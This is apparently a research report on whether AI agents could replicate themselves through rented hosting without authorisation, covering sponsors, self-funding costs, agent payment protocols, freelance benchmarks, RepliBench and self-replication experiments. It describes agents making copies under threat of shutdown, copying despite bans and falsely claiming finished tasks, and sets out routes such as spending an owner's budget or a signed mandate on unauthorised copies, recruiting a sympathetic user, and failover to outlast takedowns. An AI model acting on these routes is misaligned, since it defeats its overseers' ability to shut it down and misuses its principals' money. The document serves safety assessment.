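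Hiring a director takes much the same skill whether or not he knows the truth. The agent has to find him, explain the job and pay him on time, as any manager would. If the agent deceives him, it also has to keep up the story, which is harder if he asks to meet the investor.

A person who signs a contract for an agent with no company behind it may not realise that a court might well decide the contract is his own. Software cannot be a principal, so in law he has nobody to sign for.

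### When someone lends their name

Identity requirements mainly hinder an AI agent because it has no legal identity of its own. An agent that could act through a company would need no new ability to order a server. It would need extra skill only if nobody would lend it a legal identity and the provider checked its answers.

An agent may not need to lie to replicate if one person is willing to help it. Suppose a translation firm's agent tells one of the firm's customers that the agent is about to be shut down, and asks for help. The customer, who is fond of the agent, rents a server in his own name, truthfully tells the hosting company that he is responsible for it, and lets the agent set up a copy there. The replication is open, because neither of them has lied to the hosting company and the company can see the server. But the copy is still rogue, because a customer is not entitled to authorise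 copies of the firm's agent. The only extra thing the agent had to do was persuade someone honestly.

The copy's status could change later even if its behaviour stayed the same. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that property law can give abandoned property to a new owner when nobody can trace the old one, and that self-replicating AI complicates the rules. If the translation firm had disappeared, the customer might eventually become the copy's lawful owner. He could then authorise it, and it would no longer be rogue.

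Relying on a willing person as a sponsor makes a copy vulnerable, because he can stop paying for the server and the police can find him. If he sets up an ordinary company for the agent and remains its only member, he can also rewrite the operating agreement and keep the profits, which is why Bayern considers that arrangement fragile. To run fifty copies, an agent would need to find fifty such people or let every copy depend on one person who might change his mind.

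## Paying for its own hosting

An agent that has found a hosting company that will accept it, or a person who will let it use their name, still has to pay a monthly bill. If it earns the money itself, it no longer needs a sponsor to pay. If it earns more than it spends, it can also pay for a copy, which can then earn the money for another, and people already do each of these steps for a living.

| Step | What the agent does | Ordinary job that uses the same skill |
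|---|---|---|
| Earn | Finds customers, does the work, collects payment | Freelancer |
| Hold funds | Tracks its balance and sets money aside for bad months | Bookkeeper |
| Rent compute | Compares hosting companies and orders a server | Purchasing officer |
| Install a copy | Puts the software and memory files on the server and starts them | Deployment engineer |
| Maintain it | Fixes faults, makes backups, renews the rental | System administrator |
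| Repeat | Decides whether another copy would pay for itself | Manager of a chain of shops |

Only the last step looks peculiar to replication, and a café owner who is thinking of opening a second branch does the same sums.

### What a self-sovereign agent is

The fullest account of this loop is *Self-Sovereign Agent*, by researchers at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human participation. It has four properties:

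- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without a human overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money, computing and paid services to keep going "without a fixed human sponsor".
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, so no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behavior, strategies or tools when circumstances change.

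An agent acquires these properties over four levels. At level 1, it depends on a sponsor for its accounts, computing and money. At level 2, it covers its own costs but still depends on one host or one account. At level 3, it can set up copies of itself with other hosts and give them its keys and memory. It lasts if it makes copies faster than people remove them. At level 4, it also revises its strategies and code, testing each change before adopting it.

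The levels measure how much an agent depends on other people, not whether anyone has authorised it. The paper mostly considers agents whose developer chose their goal and deliberately left them to run alone. Such an agent could reach level 4 with its developer's approval. A rogue copy might stay at level 1 if it charged its hosting to its owner's credit card and the owner didn't notice.

Replication also raises the question of who keeps the profits. Each copy might have its own wallet, all copies might share one with the developer, or each might keep a private wallet and pay the developer a kind of tax. The researchers expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first, because developers make money from them. A developer who shares the wallet can empty it, so the first agents to pay for hosting from their own earnings may well still have a sponsor.

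### When an agent can afford a copy

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue at least covers its costs over some period, such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is expected revenue. The costs are inference (running the model), outside tools, cloud servers and storage, transaction fees, and retries (money spent on failed attempts). An agent that succeeds at one job in four has to pay for four attempts out of each fee.

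Air and colleagues ran a mid-sized open model, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, on two H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. If the pair rents for $5 to $8 an hour, 30 days cost $3,600 to $5,760. An agent with revenue of $200 a day and total costs of $150 has a daily surplus of $50. To build a reserve of one month's costs before starting a copy, it would need to save $4,500, which takes 90 days. In general, the wait is the reserve divided by the daily surplus.

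| Daily revenue | Daily surplus at a cost of $150 | Days to save $4,500 |
|---|---|---|
| $140 | –$10 | Never |
| $150 | $0 | Never |
| $160 | $10 | 450 |
| $175 | $25 | 180 |
| $200 | $50 | 90 |
| $300 | $150 | 30 |

Small changes matter a lot near the break-even point. An agent that raises its revenue by a quarter, from $160 to $200 a day, cuts the wait from fifteen months to three. The rental price matters just as much. If the server were the only cost, an agent earning $200 a day could save a month's rent in 45 days at $5 an hour, but would need 720 days at $8.

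If every copy earned as much as the original and kept its reserve untouched, the number of copies would double every 90 days, reaching sixteen after 360 days. But the copies all sell the same service, quite possibly to the same customers. Suppose those customers will spend $1,000 a day on it in total. Five copies can earn $200 each. Six earn about $167 each and still make a small profit, but seven earn about $143 each and lose money. Growth therefore stops at six, even if nobody shuts any copies down, unless the agents find something else to sell.

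A scaffold-only copy has different costs because it pays a developer each time it uses the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest public model at $8 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, $150 a day would buy 10 million input tokens and 1.75 million output tokens. The agent can spend almost nothing when nobody hires it, whereas two rented H100s cost the same whether or not there is work. A scaffold-only copy can therefore wait much longer for customers, as long as the developer leaves its account open.

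### How agents pay, and who authorises the payment

Most designs for self-funding agents use cryptocurrency, which avoids banks' identity checks. Anyone who has a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and no administrator can switch the wallet off. But many agents hold USDC, a stablecoin worth one dollar, and the company that issues it can freeze the coins in a particular wallet.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed x402, a standard for payments between programs. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a long-neglected web error code. When an agent requests a paid service, the seller's server replies with that code and a price. The agent's software signs a payment from its wallet and resends the request, and the server then provides the service. Sigil Wen, founder of the agent company Conway Research, values x402 because it removes what TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0*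 (2026) calls "the human permission layer".

x402 treats holding the key as permission to pay. The seller can check that the payment is valid, but not whether anyone authorised the agent to make it. A firm's purchasing agent and an unauthorised copy using the same key would look identical to the seller. This matters little when the sale is weather data for a cent, but a company renting out powerful servers might want to know more about the buyer.

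Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead starts with the user signing a digital "mandate", which either approves a particular purchase or sets limits in advance on what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. The seller and the payment company can check the signature, and they have a record of who agreed to what. AP2 covers cryptocurrency as well as cards, so the two systems differ in their evidence of permission, not in the kind of money they handle.

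A rogue agent could not honestly obtain a mandate without a user, but it might be able to use one that its user had already signed. If she had signed a mandate for up to $500 a month of cloud hosting, the agent could rent a server for an unauthorised copy within that limit, and every signature would be valid.

Some developers want to do without the person altogether. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents identities that are "independent of any human operator" and reputations based on verifiable records of their past work. A customer could then confirm that an agent was the same one that did a good job last month without knowing who was responsible for it.

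AI agents already seem able to pay for their own hosting. The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to February 13, 2026* (2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent paid for a server in bitcoin, set up a "child" bot there and used its own wallet to buy the child access to a model. Whether the agent had earned the money is a separate question. The account is second-hand, but nothing in it is technically surprising.

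### Shops with a sponsor

The best-documented attempt to have an AI earn money is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents in business, put a Claude model in charge of selling snacks and novelties there. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the first version lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A second version, with newer models and better tools, opened branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

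This is progress at running a shop, but the agent had a lot of help. It had no access to a payment interface, so a human checked every purchase. People also stocked the shelves and rescued it from bad deals, including a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which has been illegal in the US since 1958. Its customers were mostly employees of the company that made it.

People also worked out why the first version had failed. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them, a change the agent had not come up with itself. Anthropic also appointed another copy of Claude as "chief executive" to supervise the agent, but this was much less useful. The chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and the two agents sometimes spent the night discussing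 "eternal transcendence". An unsupervised agent would have to notice and correct faults like these itself.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within a year the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafés. The owners of one store, Andon Market in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff, but muddled their schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. RetailOwner's *When an AI agent opens a new store* put the shop's early revenue at only $2,000. One of the founders said that Luna could do each task on its own but might lack something "more strategic".

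Luna doesn't have to break even because Anthropic and Andon Labs will cover the shop's rent and running costs for three years, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). That is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it leaves the shop at level 1.

### Freelance work

Freelancing suits an agent better than shopkeeping because it requires no physical stock. The Remote Labor Index measures how well agents do freelance work, using 240 real projects from the website Upwork in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic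 reports that Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, scored 41.3%, compared with 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

These scores allow a rough estimate of profit. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the average value of a project as $632.60. If an agent's chance of success doesn't depend on the fee, Fable 5 would have earned about $100 per attempt. The testers allowed it to spend up to $150 per project, so it could easily have lost money. Fable 5.2 would earn about $261 per attempt, so with the same allowance its profit would be at least $111. The best models may therefore have become profitable at this kind of work during 2026.

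But this estimate is generous in several ways. Half of the projects paid $200 or less, and at $200 even Fable 5.2 would earn only about $83 per attempt, so the profit depends on completing some of the larger projects. Few clients would keep hiring a freelancer whose work they had to reject more than half the time. The index also leaves out projects that require direct contact with a client, and it assigns each job to the agent, so it doesn't test whether the agent could get hired.

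An agent could succeed more often by taking only the jobs it does well. Scale Labs found that early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But the agent would have to know when its work is good enough, and current models are poor at this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. For one architectural job, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own 3D model, which was much cruder, and a client who opened the files would have noticed the difference.

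Results from ordinary offices are also less encouraging than the index. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

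### Coins and promises

Some agents have become rich without doing much work. The chatbot Truth Terminal, a "crypto millionaire" according to a 2025 BBC headline, got its wealth from meme coins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mainly because other people are talking about them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* finds that most agents with wallets depend on a single source of income, usually meme coins. This money could pay for a server, but the buyers are betting on a price rather than paying for a service, and a thousand copies probably couldn't each attract the same attention.

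In February 2026 Conway Research launched Automaton, an open-source agent that, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026), would support itself by trading on prediction markets, registering web domains, cold-calling businesses and running online shops. On its *Automaton* page, Conway Research calls it the first AI that can earn its own existence and replicate "without needing a human". When the agent starts, it creates a wallet and follows a prompt from its creator. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent that does well rents another virtual machine, funds a new wallet and writes a prompt for its "child".

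Humans are more involved than the slogan suggests. A person installs the agent, writes its first instructions and can audit every change it makes to its own code. Its rules forbid it to commit fraud or deny what it is. Any child agent it creates under these terms is authorised, because the person who installed it chose software that replicates.

Conway also rents servers to agents for stablecoins, without requiring a human to set up an account. An agent can be a customer there without lying, which is good evidence that the open route exists. But this route depends on one company. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* points out that only the agent's code is open, while Conway runs the servers, the payment system and the connection to the models. A large family of Automatons on Conway's servers would still be at level 2, since Conway could stop them all.

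### What the accounts show

Three small trials give both costs and earnings. *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, by vmxd, reports a user's experience with an agent advertised for the same purpose as Automaton. In Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a developer in Poland describes giving an agent a wallet, a server and the single job of paying for itself. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* is by an AI agent called Sami, which writes as samiopenlife.

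| Trial | Length | Approximate cost | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| vmxd | 14 days | $39 | $0 |
| Manifund | A month | $300 | $1.11 |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | $2,370 | $50 |

The first agent completed 276 goals, but it had set them all itself. One was "Create live proposal batch #265", though nobody had asked for the proposals. Sami found one paying client in its second week and none afterwards. Two blogging platforms closed or suspended its accounts without giving a reason, and every bid it made on a marketplace for agents failed.

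The Polish developer's agent is the most interesting of the three because its work was good. It entered 50 contests for small paid tasks, had no entry rejected, and won twice, once against 128 competitors. All its income came from tasks that humans posted. To find out whether other agents were buying anything, the developer went through the whole x402 directory in August 2026. Its 15,155 listings had total sales of about $32,000 in 30 days, 68% of it from a single seller of gift cards. The median listing made two cents a month. The agent in the earlier example costs $4,500 a month, so the entire network's revenue would have supported seven copies of it, or two without the gift cards.

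Three trials can't show that agents are generally unable to earn a living, and the Polish developer admits that his or her own agent may be at fault. The trials also predate Fable 5.2. But they are more informative than the success stories, which tend to leave out the costs. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes an agent named Sami, apparently the same one, as the only survivor of six that a Japanese team gave $600 each. If it is the same Sami, the $600 and its $50 fee would have covered about three weeks at its budget of $30 a day, and somebody else must have paid for the rest.

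Another company, build or die, similarly claims in *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* that many agents on its platform earn money. *The Graveyard*, also by build or die, lists 66 agents that have stopped, some because their users ended them. One ran out of money while searching the wrong folder for emails it had already written.

A more plausible success is an agent that, according to its owner, published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites this case, and also a model that its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run. The blogging agent could have paid for that model and had about $5 a day left over. The same income would have covered less than a fifth of the cost of the agent on two H100s.

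### Is the rest only procurement?

ITWeb argues that only procurement separates today's agents from self-sovereign ones, and treats agents' ability to earn money online as already demonstrated. Agents have earned money online, but only a few dollars. The researchers whose work ITWeb draws on are more cautious, and list four obstacles to an agent supporting itself.

The first is poor performance on realistic paid work, for which the paper cites a score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. That score was already out of date when the paper appeared in April 2026, and the rise to 41.3% since then has made the point much weaker. The second is that no good benchmark measures revenue and costs together. This makes it harder to tell how close agents are to making a profit, but it doesn't prevent them from making one.

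The other two obstacles are more serious. Over a long job, an agent builds on its own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work on difficult problems for days, but the agent in the example has to trade for 90 days before it can afford its first copy. Agents also find it hard to revise their own instructions and tools without breaking something that used to work. In Project Vend, people made these revisions for the agent. Better models will probably help with both problems, but no model on sale has solved them yet.

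ITWeb and the researchers both give too little weight to how hard it is to find customers, which is where all three small trials failed. Human freelancers with no reviews have the same problem. Finding customers takes salesmanship, a reputation and some luck. Companies would pay a great deal for an agent that could do it, so if agents learn how, they will most likely learn from commercial training.

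Earning money is therefore the weakest point in the claim that commercial training already supplies every skill on the open route. But a rogue agent may not need to earn anything if it already controls a budget. Luna's $100,000 would have covered the example's costs of $150 a day for about 22 months. An agent with a budget of that size could skip earning, the hardest step in the loop, by spending part of the money on a server for an unauthorised copy. Its employer might mistake the charge for an ordinary hosting bill.

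## What tests show about the component skills

An agent that already controls a budget doesn't need to earn money, but it still has to rent a server, install a working copy of itself there and keep the copy running. Researchers have tested AI models on most of this work, usually because they were worried about rogue replication. Their results show which parts are still difficult for models and give some idea of whether those parts would also be difficult for an honest agent.

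### RepliBench

The broadest test is *RepliBench*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025. AISI imagined an agent that had replicated across the internet and worked backwards through everything it would have needed, a method borrowed from engineers, who use it to work out how a machine could fail. This gave four domains: obtaining model weights, obtaining resources such as money and computing, replicating onto new machines, and persisting there. The domains contain 86 tasks in 20 families. The agents worked in a sealed environment, with simulated cloud companies and payment services where possible.

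AISI tested seven models and published charts for the best five. The strongest, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families. In nine of those families, it also scored above 50% on the hardest versions of the tasks. The scoring is generous because it counts a task as a success if at least one of ten attempts works, so an agent with a 7% chance on each attempt would succeed about half the time. That is a sensible way to look for early signs of an ability, but an agent spending its own money may not get ten attempts.

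The models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface. They could navigate a cloud company's website, order a suitably sized server and send cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at the identity check, in which the agent had to deceive a simple simulated system with fabricated documents. They also struggled to get weights out of well-guarded systems and to set up an agent that would keep running reliably. AISI expected later models to do much better on the identity check.

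Some of the low scores may reflect reluctance. A few models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, while others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. Reluctance probably makes the gap between rogue and commercial skills look larger than it is, because a model is more likely to balk at forging a document than at renting a server.

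AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives newer results. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The models were still better at getting money and servers than at installing copies and keeping them running. Over a similar period, the best models' success on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. One would expect both scores to rise if replication were mostly software engineering, since developers were presumably training their models for that, but the scores could also have risen for different reasons.

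These figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they are a poor guide to what today's models cannot do.

### Which tasks the open route needs

AISI argues that a model that cannot perform every RepliBench task probably cannot replicate by itself. A developer could use this to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability. But AISI's argument works only if every task is necessary for replication, and several are necessary only for an agent that steals or hides. The table below is this report's own sorting of the tasks that AISI describes in its summary of the benchmark.

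| Task | Does the open route need it? | Commercial counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Sign up for a cloud account | Yes, unless the agent already has the use of one | Setting up services for a new office |
| Order a suitable server | Yes | Cloud engineering |
| Create a wallet and send a payment | Only if the agent pays in cryptocurrency | Paying suppliers |
| Persuade people to give money | No, if the agent has a budget or earns fees | Sales and fundraising |
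| Deceive an identity check | No, but a disguised route may | None, apart from security testing |
| Get weights out of a guarded system | No, if the agent uses open weights or rents its model | None, apart from security testing |
| Install copies that install further copies | Yes | Automated software deployment |
| Set up an agent that keeps running | Yes | Server maintenance |
| Direct a network of machines from one place | Only if the copies have to work together | Managing a company's computers |

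Two of the three tasks the models did worst on, passing an identity check and obtaining guarded weights, do not arise for an agent that uses its owner's hosting account and an open-weight model. The third, keeping an agent running, matters on every route. Companies also badly want agents that keep running, because a business such as an online shop needs them to work through the weekend.

AISI's results for persistence are hard to interpret because its definition of the domain covers both keeping access to a machine and avoiding a return to human control. An honest agent needs to keep its access, but avoiding human control may require different skills, and a single score for the whole domain combines the two. AISI's later report also assumes that a real replicator would have to complete its steps "while remaining undetected". That would make every step harder, but an agent that rents openly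 does not have to hide.

### Breaking in and installing a copy

In the break-in experiments by Air and colleagues, the rise from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 came mostly from the models getting better at installing software, rather than at hacking. The table shows how many runs reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (36 runs) | Opus 4.5 (37 runs) | Opus 4.6 (36 runs) |
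|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Weights in place | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Model started | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Model answering requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Opus 4 broke into the target every time but usually failed to copy the weights to it. Opus 4.5 usually copied the weights but could not get the model to respond. OpenAI's models had the same trouble. GPT-5 took control of the target in 45 of 47 runs but never started the model, while GPT-5.4 got a model to respond in 12 of 36 runs.

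Open replication also requires the later stages. An agent that has rented a server still has to copy about 119 gigabytes of weights onto it, install the program that runs the model, and check that the model responds. If Opus 4.6 can do this on a machine it has broken into, it can very likely do it on one it has rented, where it can take its time and ask the hosting company for help.

The break-in has little bearing on replication through legitimate accounts. The researchers had also made it easy by giving each target one deliberate weakness and leaving login details where an intruder would find them. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such targets to "soft jelly" and said that an intruder who sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous.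 A paying customer doesn't have this problem because, as Air and colleagues point out, people who run AI models routinely move files of this size.

The researchers also told the agents to install a working model and not to stop until it was running, so the experiments were less spontaneous than "self-replicate" suggests. The Claude and GPT agents used Qwen's weights instead of their own. That is a serious limitation if the question is whether Claude can copy Claude, but a Claude agent on the open route would also lack access to its own weights and might make the same substitution.

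In the most relevant run, Air and colleagues started one agent, based on the small open model Qwen3.6-27B, on a rented server in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did so to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The servers came from three commercial hosting companies, which shows that working copies can run on ordinary rented hardware. But the researchers had opened the accounts and paid the bills, and the agents got into the servers by hacking.

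Pan and colleagues' 2025 study at Fudan University was closer to the open route because the researchers supplied the login. Its best result, seven successes in ten trials, came from Qwen2.5-32B, a small model even by the standards of the time. Opus 4, a stronger and more recent model, did badly at a similar job in the later experiments, but it had to install a model almost four times the size and was using different software. These differences make results hard to compare across experiments, so the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 on one fixed task is better evidence of progress.

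### Copying to serve customers and copying to survive

Comparing how the same model copies itself for an ordinary business reason and under threat should show whether survival takes a special skill. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiments come closest to this comparison. Liu and colleagues added a termination test to an earlier test on load balancing. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports both, with ten trials per model in each.

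To pass the load-balancing test, the agent had to bring an overloaded service back to a healthy state. To pass the termination test, it had to set up a separate deployment that the automated shutdowns did not affect. "Excess copies" in the table means the agent made more copies than the task needed.

| Model | Load balancing: completed | Load balancing: excess copies | Termination: completed | Termination: excess copies |
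|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 0% | 30% |

Every model in the table did worse under threat of termination, although the technical difference is small. One command adds copies to a deployment and another creates a new deployment, and system administrators routinely use both.

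The models had difficulty telling whether their first repair had worked. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen2.5-72B kept adding copies to the deployment that the process was shrinking. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working separate deployment, saw that the old one was still shrinking, concluded that it had failed, and set up another. An engineer whose website kept losing servers would have to make the same diagnosis, so the termination test seems to involve harder troubleshooting rather than a skill unique to survival. A good engineer would also ask who was removing the servers and why, but that is a matter of respecting other people's decisions rather than of skill.

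Poor diagnosis may also explain some of the excess copies. Zhang and colleagues found that models generally made fewer of them when they reasoned before acting. Qwen3-32B, for example, made too many copies in all its load-balancing trials without reasoning and in 80% of those with it. They suggest that an agent may go on copying because it isn't sure whether it has finished, though they mostly attribute the excess copies to survival pressure, which they think can lead agents to use aggressive strategies.

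Their more direct evidence about survival is thin. When they forbade agents to use the cluster's resources, o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials, down from nine. When they added that failure would lead to its shutdown, it copied itself in three. They write that this shows a "concerning tendency", but the difference is a single trial. They also write that the Claude models obeyed the ban perfectly, but in their own results Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in every trial.

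These tests provide little evidence about the rest of the open route. The researchers supplied the servers and gave the agents permission to use them. The closed models copied only their scaffolds, not their weights. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

### From single steps to a whole route

An agent can be good at every step of a route and still be unlikely to complete it. Suppose the route has n steps, the agent completes each one with probability p, and any failure ends the attempt. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing the route is pⁿ. For ten steps, that is about 35% when p is 90%, and about 90% when p is 99%.

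Experiments show the same effect. In the break-in experiments, the open model Qwen3.5-122B averaged an 85% success rate over nine steps, but only 9 of its 47 runs (19%) ended with a working copy. In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, in simplified tests without some of the usual security.

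Anthropic said small models could manage the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Outside experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario worth considering but said nobody yet knew how likely it was. They disagreed mainly about hijacked devices, which an agent renting its servers would not need.

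The formula underestimates the chance of success when an agent can try again. If the agent notices each failure and gets one more attempt, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 90%. Checking its own work can therefore help an agent as much as making far fewer mistakes, so the runs in which agents misjudged their own repairs are a bad sign for long-term replication. An agent also gets no second attempt after some mistakes, such as deleting its only backup or sending its savings to the wrong wallet.

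Keeping a copy running is harder than installing it because the work never ends. Suppose the agent faces one problem each day that would end the operation if handled badly. An agent that handles 99% of them correctly has a 40% chance of lasting 90 days and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. At 99.9%, the chances are 91% and 69%. No published test has measured a model's reliability near these levels over months.

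Developers are trying hard to sell this kind of reliability. Air and colleagues note that the leading companies are training models to be more autonomous and to pursue long-term goals. They cite METR's estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months. For computer security tasks, AISI estimates a doubling time of eight months at most. A rogue agent trying to run a server for a year would need much the same improvement as an agent running a customer's website for that long.

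A rogue copy may need more reliability than a shop's agent, though. If a shop's agent breaks down twice a year and someone has to spend an afternoon repairing it, the owner will probably still be very happy with it. A rogue copy that broke down as often would probably not last the year, because it would have nobody to repair it. Customers might therefore stop paying for more reliability before agents had enough to survive alone.

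But a replicating agent can make up the difference by running several copies. If one copy has a 40% chance of lasting 90 days, three copies have a 78% chance that at least one will, if their failures are independent. The survivor could then replace the others. Companies run spare servers for the same reason. The real benefit would be smaller because copies of one agent would tend to make the same mistakes, but no single copy would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Long-term reliability therefore looks like a commercial skill that a rogue agent might need more of, and it doesn't meet the definition of a residual skill.

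### The paid route has no full test

No published test appears to cover the whole process of an agent replicating through paid hosting. The agent would have to open an account with a real hosting company, pay with money it controls, install a working copy of itself, and keep both itself and the copy running for months. The copy would then have to do the same.

Existing tests leave out different parts of replication through legitimate accounts. RepliBench includes signing up for a cloud account and installing copies, but as separate tasks with simulated companies. Pan and colleagues and the Shanghai researchers supplied the machines, while Air and colleagues had their agents break into machines. *SOCK*, whose tasks include copying a program and scheduling it to restart, excludes buying computing because access to money is complicated to simulate. RTTNews' *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models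 Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that Anthropic's experiments in October 2026 did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

The OpenClaw agent that reportedly rented a server for its "child" in February 2026 did several of the missing steps in the real world. One success is weak evidence of how often such attempts fail, and nobody has reported how long the child lasted or whether it later paid for a copy of its own.

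The missing test would be fairly easy to run. Air and colleagues put the price of a server that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so hosting one copy for 90 days would cost $2,160 to $4,320. Researchers could give an agent that money, permission to make a fixed number of copies, and the task of keeping them all running without help. The agent would need the same skills as one acting without authorisation. The researchers would need the hosting company's consent and someone ready to close the accounts, but they would not have to build weak targets or forge documents. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that commercial training supplies every skill on the open route rests on good evidence about renting and installing, but much weaker evidence about earning money and surviving for months without help.

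## Whether open replication survives attempts to stop it

An agent that could run a server for a year without help might still lose it quickly if the hosting company closed its account. Honest businesses also lose accounts, after a missed payment or a mistaken fraud alert, and most soon find another supplier. Whether a rogue agent could keep replicating through legitimate accounts depends on whether it could also find new suppliers, and on what it would need if people kept trying to stop it.

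### Persistence, stealth and shutdown evasion

Lists of dangerous skills often put these three abilities together, but an open replicator would need them at different times.

| Ability | What it involves | Ordinary counterpart | Does an open replicator need it before anyone objects? | Does it need it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Restarting after faults, keeping backups and a spare server | Backups and failover | Yes | Yes |
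| Stealth | Concealing the activity or the party behind it | Privacy and security work | No | Only if the people who object can act on whatever they find |
| Shutdown evasion | Running on after somebody has decided to stop it | Continuity planning | No | Yes |

Failover is the automatic switch to a spare server when the main one stops responding. The software responds the same way to a fire and a closed account, so a system built to survive accidents will also survive some deliberate shutdowns. An agent that can set up failover for a shop can therefore already survive the first attempt to stop it, provided nobody closes the spare server too.

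A spare server that protects an agent against a fire may not protect it against a person who wants to stop it, because that person will look for the spare. Continuity planning covers some opponents, such as a supplier that cuts off a customer during a dispute. But when a court orders a firm to stop trading, its managers are supposed to obey, and few customers would pay for an agent that got around the order. Commercial training is therefore much more likely to prepare an agent for one supplier's refusal than for a ban that every supplier enforces.

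Stealth differs more from its ordinary counterpart, commercial security work. Most of that work protects a system's contents, for instance by encrypting customers' records, but doesn't hide that the system exists or who rents it. A rogue agent in hiding would mainly need to keep anyone from finding its server, and it would hardly matter if someone read its translations. The exception is break-in tests that a bank might commission without warning its staff, in which the testers try to avoid detection. A model might learn stealth from that work, but a developer could leave it out of training far more easily than backups.

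### The race between new copies and takedowns

*Self-Sovereign Agent* gives a simple condition for a family of copies to survive people's attempts to remove it:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which each copy starts new ones, and λ_takedown is the rate at which copies are lost. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that the family of copies can then survive the loss of any one of them, so the agent can treat each server as disposable.

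The agent in the earlier cost example could afford one new copy every 90 days. Suppose hosting companies close its accounts after an average of 60 days, and each closure ends a copy. Each copy would then produce an average of 60 ÷ 90 = 0.67 new copies. A hundred copies would produce 67, those would produce about 44, and the copies would die out after about 300 had existed, including the original hundred.

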